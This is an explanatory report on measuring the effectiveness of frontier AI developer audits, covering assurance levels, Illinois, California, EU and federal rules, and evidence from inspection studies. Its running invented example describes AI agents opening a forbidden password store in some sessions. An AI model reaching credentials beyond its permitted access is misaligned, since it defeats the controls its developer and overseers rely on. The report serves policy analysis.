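# Measuring whether audits of frontier AI developers work

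## What it means to audit an AI developer and to judge the audits

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Outsiders have mostly had to judge these companies by their public products and what the companies chose to publish. In an audit, an independent examiner also sees confidential material and reports on it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, credits three US states with the legal groundwork. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Those who require, pay for or rely on such audits will eventually have to judge whether the audits work, and their answer will depend a good deal on what they measure.

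### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as an outside party rigorously verifying what developers claim about safety and security, and evaluating how well their systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, for example that the company ran a safety test in the way it described. Evaluation is broader and includes any measurement or analysis of the company's systems and conduct. The standards are the company's own policies, the applicable regulations and industry good practice. The paper acknowledges that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, so an auditor may end up holding a company to little more than its own policies.

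The definition comes from people who want more auditing. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the non-profit institute AVERI (Fortune, 2026), and his *The Launch of AVERI* describes its aim as promoting frontier AI auditing more than carrying it out. Others use the word far more loosely. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation. Her *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* observes that people treat "auditing", "red teaming" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as names for dramatically different activities. One of her examples is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditors calculate a specific bias metric, which makes tools comparable but is a poor way to discover forms of discrimination that nobody thought to list.

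An audit of a frontier AI developer can cover several things. The most obvious is the model itself, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An audit can also cover safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The company's security matters because a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without those filters. Internal use matters too, because employees and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) work with versions that the public never sees. Finally, an audit can examine how the company decides whether a model is fit for release, including the evidence it uses and the commercial pressure it faces.

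In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort what an audit can examine into model, system and governance levels. They are writing about a company's own audit department, but outside auditors must also choose which level to examine. They judge that conclusions about a model become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and that conclusions about governance last longest and take the fewest resources to obtain.

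Outside examiners have so far concentrated on models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Such a test can be right about the model and still mislead people about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditors may have tested the flagship product while the company was running a riskier research model with broader permissions internally. Engineers may have relaxed a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may do harm once somebody connects it to a chain of tools. Academic auditors make the same mistake. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, cites one that claimed to assess systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the accuracy of the model inside them.

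METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one attempt at the wider view. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed each participating company. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

### How much confidence an audit gives

The conclusions auditors can reach depend heavily on what the company lets them see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this dependence explicit. Each level adds to the access auditors had at the previous one.

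| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents about that system | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
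| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. A partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; policies that staff ignore, in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools themselves |
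| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs; checks on computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-4 the conclusion should hold even if the company cheats at every opportunity, the standard used in arms control. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 currently infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier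 AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Recent practice is near the bottom of this scale. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire, which is roughly AAL-1 access. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published account. The levels describe only the auditor's access, so readers have to consider separately how this veto could affect what is published.

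The arrangement of November 2026 is harder to place on the AAL scale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the materials that assessors may receive, depending on the project: saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible engineers. This technical access goes well beyond AAL-1. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed to limits on assessors' contact with staff. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen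 the relationships. For now, the interviews seem more limited than AAL-2 requires, which matters because auditors use interviews to learn whether staff follow written policies.

### The developer, the audit and the programme

An assurance level describes how confident one can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the developer is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Careless auditors can also approve a careful developer, so a developer's safety doesn't show whether the audit was done well. To judge the audit itself, Brundage and colleagues suggest asking whether a second team with the same access would reach the same conclusion. They also suggest creating an oversight body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

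An audit programme is all the audits under one law or agreement, together with the rules for choosing auditors, reporting and follow-up. A programme can fail even if every audit in it is excellent, because it leaves out the riskiest developer or because companies ignore the reports. It might also do some good with mediocre audits, if companies fix problems because they expect to be inspected. A government deciding whether to continue, expand or redesign its audits needs to know whether the programme as a whole works.

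Governments do not often seek such answers. The inspection toolkit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls for regular evaluation of inspection results. Yet in 2021 the OECD found that fewer than a quarter of its members systematically assess whether regulations achieve their objectives. Britain's Food Standards Agency cites this figure in its discussion of how to measure success.

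For AI, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) defines an audit as successful if its information guides further development and the resulting model then passes. This is more demanding than asking whether the auditors were competent, because it also covers whether the model was fixed. But it applies to only one model and one set of tests, while the people who run an audit programme are also accountable for developers nobody examined and hazards the tests left out.

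### From an audit to lower risk

Funding for audits is meant to reduce risk in several steps. The money provides resources, auditors use them to complete audits and find problems, developers fix the problems, and the fixes reduce risk. Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

Suppose a developer has a rule that its AI agents may read and edit code but may not open the store of passwords for its servers. The software only records violations, and nobody reads the records, but the company's documents say that the software enforces the rule. A supervisor, meaning a public authority that oversees developers, auditors or both, hires a team of five for four months. Spending and staff numbers have now risen, but nobody has learned anything yet.

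When the team files its report, the number of completed audits rises by one. It would also have risen by one if the team had read the written rule and assumed, without checking, that the developer followed it. An AAL-1 team might well have done that, because auditors at that level tend to miss gaps between documents and practice.

This team has AAL-2 access and asks for the logs. It samples 500 agent sessions and discovers that an agent opened the password store in 20 of them. The team formally records the problem as a finding, which raises the number of findings by one but does not reduce the danger.

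The company then changes the software so that it blocks the agents, and tells the supervisor it has done so. The number of closed findings rises by one, on the company's word. A month later, an outside tester gives agents the same sort of task and has them try to reach the store by several routes. Every attempt fails. The number of verified fixes rises only after this test, because a verified fix is a repair that someone other than the audited company has tested and found to work.

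The informative measure of risk is the number of sessions in which an agent reaches the passwords, which fell from 20 in 500 to none in the retest. But the retest would miss the remaining risk if engineers found the block annoying and copied the passwords into a file that the agents can read. Repairing a single access rule is also little evidence about the chance of a serious accident at the company, let alone in the industry.

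An audit that finds a problem may not lead the company to fix it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gathered 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports on frontier models. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no public company response that was specific and proportionate. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the figure doesn't show how many remain unfixed. But outsiders can't tell from the number of findings alone what happened to them. Miranda Bogen of CDT advises deciding in advance what follows from an assessment's conclusions, because she has seen companies find a problem interesting and go ahead anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change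 companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

### Output measures and outcome measures

Output measures count what the programme does, such as audits completed or findings issued, while outcome measures capture what changed in the world, such as a hazard removed or fewer injuries. In the invented case, the report and the finding are outputs. The blocked route to the passwords is an outcome, as any later drop in accidents would be. People who study regulators call the money and staff that go into the programme inputs. Until someone tests the repair, a closed finding shows only that a company sent a message, even though it looks like an outcome.

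Regulators find outputs much easier to count than outcomes. In 2008 European environmental inspectorates, working through their network IMPEL, cut about 250 candidate indicators to ten. Nine of the ten in IMPEL's *Developing performance indicators for environmental inspection systems* are inputs or outputs, such as the number of inspectors, the number of site visits and the share of planned inspections carried out. The tenth counts compliant and non-compliant installations, which measures compliance but not the quality of the air or water. The OECD noticed a similar emphasis on inputs and outputs in the quarterly statistics of OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency.

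There are good reasons for this. The OECD lists the obstacles to measuring outcomes: data are scarce, other factors affect the results, and it is hard to attribute a change to the regulator's actions. If break-ins at AI companies fell next year, the audits might be the cause, or attackers might have switched to easier targets. Outcome measures can also reduce transparency. *Contextualizing the trend from output to outcome measurement* examined the Dutch pension system after its performance indicators moved from outputs to outcomes. The main outcome measured was the system's long-term viability, and the system became less transparent to its stakeholders. An OECD review of environmental enforcement in ten countries found no set of outcome indicators that was best everywhere. The right indicators depended on their purpose and on how well they could be interpreted alongside inputs and outputs.

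The choice first affects budgets, well before anyone publishes a result. Regulators use performance measures to show that they give value for money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Three million dollars would then buy five to ten AAL-1 audits, or at most about three AAL-2 audits. A supervisor whose funding depends on the number of audits completed has a strong incentive to buy AAL-1 audits, which would probably have missed the password store.

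Public trust is also at stake. Many people take an audit to guarantee more than the auditor agreed to check, which accountants call the expectations gap. A newspaper reader who learns that all five developers were audited could easily conclude that all five are safe. Bogen warns of checkbox exercises that give false confidence, and a programme that advertises how many audits it has completed invites that misreading even when the individual reports state their limits carefully.

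Companies prepare for whatever the supervisor measures, and a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for its value (Goodhart's law). A developer will improve its policies if it expects auditors to read them, and it has a reason to fix its security controls if it expects an outside tester to return in a month and try to get past them.

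## What current audit rules require to be done, reported and fixed

Supervisors can measure only what somebody has recorded, so the audit rules that governments adopt now will largely determine what they can measure later. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier AI developers to undergo regular outside audits, and those audits don't begin until 2028. California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The European Union can examine a model itself and demand changes. Six companies have promised the White House that they will use external auditors, but the promise isn't legally binding. None of these arrangements appears to require an outsider to test whether a company has fixed the problems an auditor found.

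### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting for large AI developers. The Illinois law goes further by also requiring developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, so no developer has yet had to complete one.

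Revenue is a rough guide to danger, because a laboratory well funded by investors but with no products could train a very capable model and remain below the threshold.

The auditor will judge each company mostly against its own safety framework. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish this framework and update it every year. It must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, their cybersecurity, their internal governance and the risks from using their models internally. Including internal use is an improvement. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists three matters for the auditor: whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)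 describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended.

An auditor who checks whether controls work should catch the discrepancy at the invented developer, whose documents wrongly claimed that software kept AI agents out of the password store. The company could then change the software so that it blocks the agents, or change the document to say that the software only records violations. Either change would remove the discrepancy, but only the first would protect the passwords. An auditor might still object to the second as a material gap, depending on how they interpret that phrase. Auditors also have less to test when a company's framework is vague.

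LegiScan's summary mentions requirements for access to audit results and for reporting, retaining and publishing them, but not for fixing the problems audits find. MS Law Group expected companies to publish a summary of each audit and give regulators a redacted version. If the law works this way in practice, the public will see only the published summary. People could count an audit but not learn from it if that summary were a page stating only that the audit took place and that the company broadly complied.

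Pressure to repair would have to come mainly from the Illinois attorney general, who alone enforces the Act. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the maximum civil penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One million dollars is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to be audited, and roughly the price of a single AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, but that again depends on what the published summary reveals. The next year's auditor could check whether the password store had been secured, but by then it might have been open for another twelve months.

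### California regulates the auditors

The bill that became SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, originally required independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is quite detailed about what the auditor must report:

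- the audit's scope, objectives and results, with the documentation needed to support the results;
- for each deficiency, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address it;
- whether the company has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, as far as they fall within the audit's scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access or evidence.

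This would be a very useful record for judging an audit programme. The statement of limitations alone would help a reader tell an audit that examined 500 agent sessions from one that examined a policy document. But the audited company is the only party the auditor has to give the report to. Neither is legally required to publish it or send it to the state, and the company doesn't have to adopt the suggested measures or explain why it hasn't. Auditors must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an audit long afterwards.

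An investigation starts with a complaint, however. Anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor through the state's website. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry, may then investigate, obtain the information it needs and remove the auditor. This is the closest California comes to a back-check, meaning an independent repeat of part of an audit. It won't show how often auditors get things wrong, because the agency will look at audits that drew complaints rather than a random sample. Outsiders seldom see the reports, so most well-informed complaints will probably come from people inside the auditing firm or the audited company.

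AB 1405 also sets rules on independence. Auditors may not audit their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating for one as soon as their part in it ends.

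The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors. An auditor may apply to the state for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the criteria, which include technical staff and freedom from the audited company's control. The company may pay the IVO market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, on changes in its funding or governance relevant to its independence, and on changes to its application. It doesn't have to report how many audits it completed or what it found.

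Legislators also narrowed what a covered audit examines. An earlier version of SB 813 defined such an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. The final version refers to internal controls, processes and systems, but a company can have respectable controls and still run a dangerous AI system.

SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, but a developer might choose an audit partly because it could help in a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The clause covers performing the audit, not fixing the problems it finds, so a developer gets some credit for the audit alone. Ignoring the auditor's report would still be risky, because a claimant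 who obtained it could show that the company knew about the problem.

#### The executive order and the expert group

Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO application rules from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the registry from January 2029 to December 2027. The order binds the agency but does not change the ban on unregistered auditors working, which still takes effect in January 2029. For about a year, California may therefore have a registry that auditors do not have to join.

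The order also called for the agency to work with national experts on recommendations for stricter laws. The agency was to consider placing IVOs inside large developers to carry out periodic audits, and having them verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, announced the agency's recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

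CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to companies. If the state assigned auditors, they would have less reason to fear losing the next contract after reporting an embarrassing problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them.

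These are still recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and until one becomes law, California developers have no general duty to be audited. Emergency shutdown would also be a drastic response to most findings. A governor is unlikely to shut down a popular AI service because a company has been slow to protect a password store, so enforcing ordinary repairs would require a milder power.

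### The European Union can demand changes

Article 92 of the EU AI Act (2024) allows a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, or to judge a company's compliance when the documents the company has supplied are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code. The Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, so a model could go for years without one and the company wouldn't have broken any rule.

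The Act goes further than either state on fixing problems. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the company reduce the risk. The Commission may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $300 million, a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single repeat violation. But the threshold for requesting that a company reduce a risk is high, and one badly guarded password store might well not meet it.

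The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) provides for regular outside assessment. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Anyone calculating coverage would therefore need to know how often companies used each exception. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office. The public gets only summaries of the companies' own risk reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

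### Federal promises and proposals

The American federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and a company could comply with it by commissioning a perfunctory audit.

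The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill that has not become law, but a federal law could change how developers comply with Illinois's SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure by which the state agency identifies federal rules, including rules on independent audits, that are at least as strict as its own. Developers can then satisfy the corresponding part of SB 315 by following those federal rules. If Congress required audits but kept the results confidential, Illinois residents might learn less than they would have under SB 315, unless the state insisted on equivalent publication.

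### The rules compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody has to | Providers the AI Office selects; Code signatories, with exceptions | Six signatories |
| Who does it? | An independent third party that the developer retains | A registered auditor; an IVO if the client wants one | The AI Office or its experts; independent evaluators under the Code | An external auditor |
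| How often? | Yearly from January 2028 | No schedule | At the AI Office's discretion; under the Code, as part of assessing a model's risks | No enforceable schedule |
| Against what standard? | The law and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Duties in the Act; systemic risk | No enforceable standard |
| What does the public see? | A summary of the audit | Details of the auditor, not the audit report | Summaries of company risk reports, where necessary | Whatever companies release |
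| Must the company repair problems? | No specific duty in the bill summary; penalties for violations | No; the auditor suggests remedies | The Commission can request measures, backed by fines | No enforceable duty |
| Who checks the repair? | Possibly the next year's auditor | Nobody in particular | The AI Office, if it evaluates again | Nobody in particular |
| What could an outsider calculate? | Audits completed; perhaps coverage and findings | Number of registered auditors and IVOs | Little beyond what companies choose to publish | Only what companies announce |

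Illinois will give outsiders the most information about audits. Anyone could count the published summaries to learn how many audits developers had completed. Calculating coverage, the share of developers, models or practices in scope that auditors examined, also requires a list of the companies that should have had an audit. Private companies don't always disclose their revenue, but Carahsoft notes that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. If the agency publishes their names, outsiders could calculate coverage of developers. For example, if five companies had filed and four of them had published summaries, coverage would be 80 per cent. Coverage of models and practices would be harder to establish, because the summaries would have to state what each auditor examined and left out. California requires auditors to record this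 information, but the public won't see their reports.

Outsiders can count findings in Illinois only if the summaries contain enough detail. They would also need to know how severe each finding is, since a missing signature and an open password store are both findings. They won't be able to count verified fixes under any of the four arrangements unless companies volunteer the evidence, because no rule clearly requires anyone to produce it. If a finding from 2028 is absent from the 2029 summary, the company may have fixed the problem, the new auditor may have looked elsewhere, or the company may have rewritten its framework.

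Officials can study problems that auditors missed more easily than the public can. From January 2027, Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An official who learns of a break-in can look up what the company's auditor reported about the same controls a few months earlier, unless that part was removed from the version sent to the state. The public will get aggregated information about incidents in the agency's report, which cannot include trade secrets or details that would compromise security. Aggregated information can show how many incidents happened in a year, but not how many happened at companies that had just passed their audits.

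## Audits completed: what the count shows and when it misleads

Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the number completed will probably be the first figure anyone publishes about them. A count of audits has uses, and in some circumstances more audits make companies safer, though people who study regulation tend to dismiss such figures.

### What a simple count can tell

A clerk can count audits from the dates reports arrived, at almost no cost and without understanding AI. The figure is ready as soon as the reports are due, whereas a fall in accidents may take years to appear. The count is also hard to dispute, because a developer and a supervisor who argue for months about whether a finding is serious will seldom disagree about whether a report exists. They must agree beforehand on what qualifies as an audit, though, because an AAL-1 audit and an AAL-2 audit each add one to the total.

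The count is most valuable when a programme exists on paper but has largely stopped operating. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's state labour inspectorates visited companies 624,014 times in 1991 and 133,564 times in 2023, a fall of 79 per cent. The number of inspectors fell by only 37 per cent, so each one was making about a third as many visits. Visits by Germany's accident insurers, which also inspect workplaces, fell much less. A minister can see from these counts that something has changed without anyone having to judge the quality of the visits. The counts don't explain the decline, though the review cites an estimate that 40 per cent of supervisory capacity now goes to other areas of law, such as emission control.

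### Coverage is a fraction

A count of completed audits means little without coverage, the share of what was in scope that auditors examined. Schubert and colleagues cite International Labour Organization figures for 75 countries. In 71 per cent of them, inspectors made fewer than half as many visits as there were workplaces subject to inspection. Coverage must have been even lower wherever inspectors visited the same workplace more than once, because repeat visits raise the number of inspections but not the number of workplaces covered.

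The answer also depends on the denominator. Suppose a state has five frontier AI developers, and each hires an auditor who examines its flagship model and a few of its safety practices.

| What is in scope | Number in scope | Number examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Models, including those used only internally | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Safety practices described in the developers' frameworks | 40 | 12 | 30% |

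The state could truthfully announce full coverage even though auditors had not examined three-quarters of the models. Coverage also gives every item equal weight. If auditors examined 19 of the 20 models and left out the most capable one, coverage of models would be 95 per cent, but the public might know nothing about the largest risk.

A supervisor learns least from coverage of developers where the law requires an audit of every developer every year, as SB 315 does. If all the companies obey, coverage is 100 per cent each year and the number of audits equals the number of companies above the revenue threshold. The total would rise from five to seven if two more companies grew past $500 million, and it would fall if two of them merged, but neither change would have anything to do with the audits. A shortfall identifies a company that broke the law, but a full count shows only that every company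 was audited on time, however well or badly the auditors did their work.

### Do inspections change what companies do?

A full count would still be good news if merely going through an audit tended to make a company safer. This is plausible, since the company might fix what the auditor objected to, learn from the auditor, or pay more attention to safety for a while.

It is difficult to test whether inspections reduce injuries because inspectors don't choose workplaces at random. They often go where there has just been an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Injury rates also usually fall back after a sudden rise, whether or not anyone visits, which can make inspections look better than they are. Voluntary schemes can also look effective when they aren't. Levine, an economist at Berkeley, explained why to a Congressional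 subcommittee in 2012, using the example of an American scheme that admits only workplaces with fewer injuries than their industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods have no effect. Two years later some firms will have improved by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have become safer. Comparisons between AI developers that volunteer for audits and those that don't will have a similar problem.

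#### Workplaces in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms, each matched to an inspected firm by industry and region, and as closely as possible by size. After an inspection, injuries fell 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell 26 per cent relative to the comparison firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury fell about 18 per cent, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries more than minor ones.

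The researchers took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often order firms to keep better logs, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more people are hurt. Reported injury rates at very large American manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. An AI developer's incident reports might well rise after its first audit for the same reason.

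In a review of the paper, the US Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its firms. They had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that Cal/OSHA selected but its inspectors skipped. Levine was therefore a little generous when he told Congress that his team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The department does accept that the two groups had similar trends before the inspections, and that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement. The results cover only single-site firms with at least ten employees in California's most dangerous industries.

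Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. Schubert and colleagues combined twelve publications on inspections and injuries, including the California study, and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. The plausible range was 3 to 43 per cent, and the two most recent publications alone showed a reduction of 11 per cent. Almost all the variation between the studies came from real differences in what they examined, not chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular inspectorate.

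#### Banks and thrifts

Bank examination is closer to the audit of an AI developer, since a small number of examiners spend a long time inside a complicated company. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) matched similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors and compared how risky they became. The US Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, and its staff spend more time on the largest banks in each. A mid-sized bank may be the largest in one district, while an almost identical bank is the twentieth largest in another and so gets less attention.

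In the 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues found that the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying on time was 15 to 25 per cent lower at the banks at the top of their districts. They estimate that earnings are 9 to 10 per cent less volatile at banks that receive 20 per cent more supervisory hours. The closely watched banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn less. The difference in risk was largest in downturns, so *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) recommends judging supervision over a complete economic cycle. Supervision judged only during a boom could appear to achieve little.

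The study can't rule out that top-ranked banks differed in some other way, such as facing less competition, and it doesn't identify what the supervisors did that worked. The result is also hard to apply to audit counts, because the researchers measured hours of attention, not the number of examinations. It supports making each examination longer as much as carrying out more of them.

A much blunter experiment took place in the 1980s, when the federal supervisor of thrifts (savings institutions that mostly lend for homes) moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned, and the two remaining field agents had to monitor almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

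Kandrac and Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that the thrifts then made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because the supervisor took longer to close insolvent institutions. In 1986 the authorities sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking then stopped, according to a 2017 version of the paper.

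In Kandrac and Schlusche's thrift study, supervisory staff left because of an office move, not because of the thrifts' condition. This matters because a bad economy can make lenders riskier and leave their supervisors short of staff at the same time, which Manela (2018), discussing the paper at a conference, listed among the difficulties any such study faces. Kandrac and Schlusche also found none of the same patterns at otherwise similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor. The thrift study is therefore perhaps the most convincing evidence that examination restrains companies.

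The case also shows that a simple count can be useful. There were two agents for almost 500 thrifts, and the authorities could have noticed the problem from the number of examinations long before the failures.

But all these examiners worked for the government, and they or their colleagues could impose penalties. If a bank ignores the Federal Reserve's concerns, the Fed can fine it or restrict its growth, dividends or mergers. In Illinois, an AI developer's auditor will work for a firm that the developer hired and will have no such powers. Audits of AI developers may therefore work less well than the results for banks and workplaces suggest.

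### More inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled the rate at which the state's environmental regulator inspected a group of industrial plants. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers had it assign the extra inspections at random. The plants' compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly, even though the inspection count had doubled.

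The researchers suspected that the regulator had sent the extra inspectors to the wrong plants, rather than that inspections don't work, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose for itself. In a hypothetical group of 100 plants with 10 extreme polluters, 20 random inspections would find about two of them. If the regulator's suspicions are right half the time, 20 inspections of its own choosing would find all ten, but the count of completed inspections would be the same.

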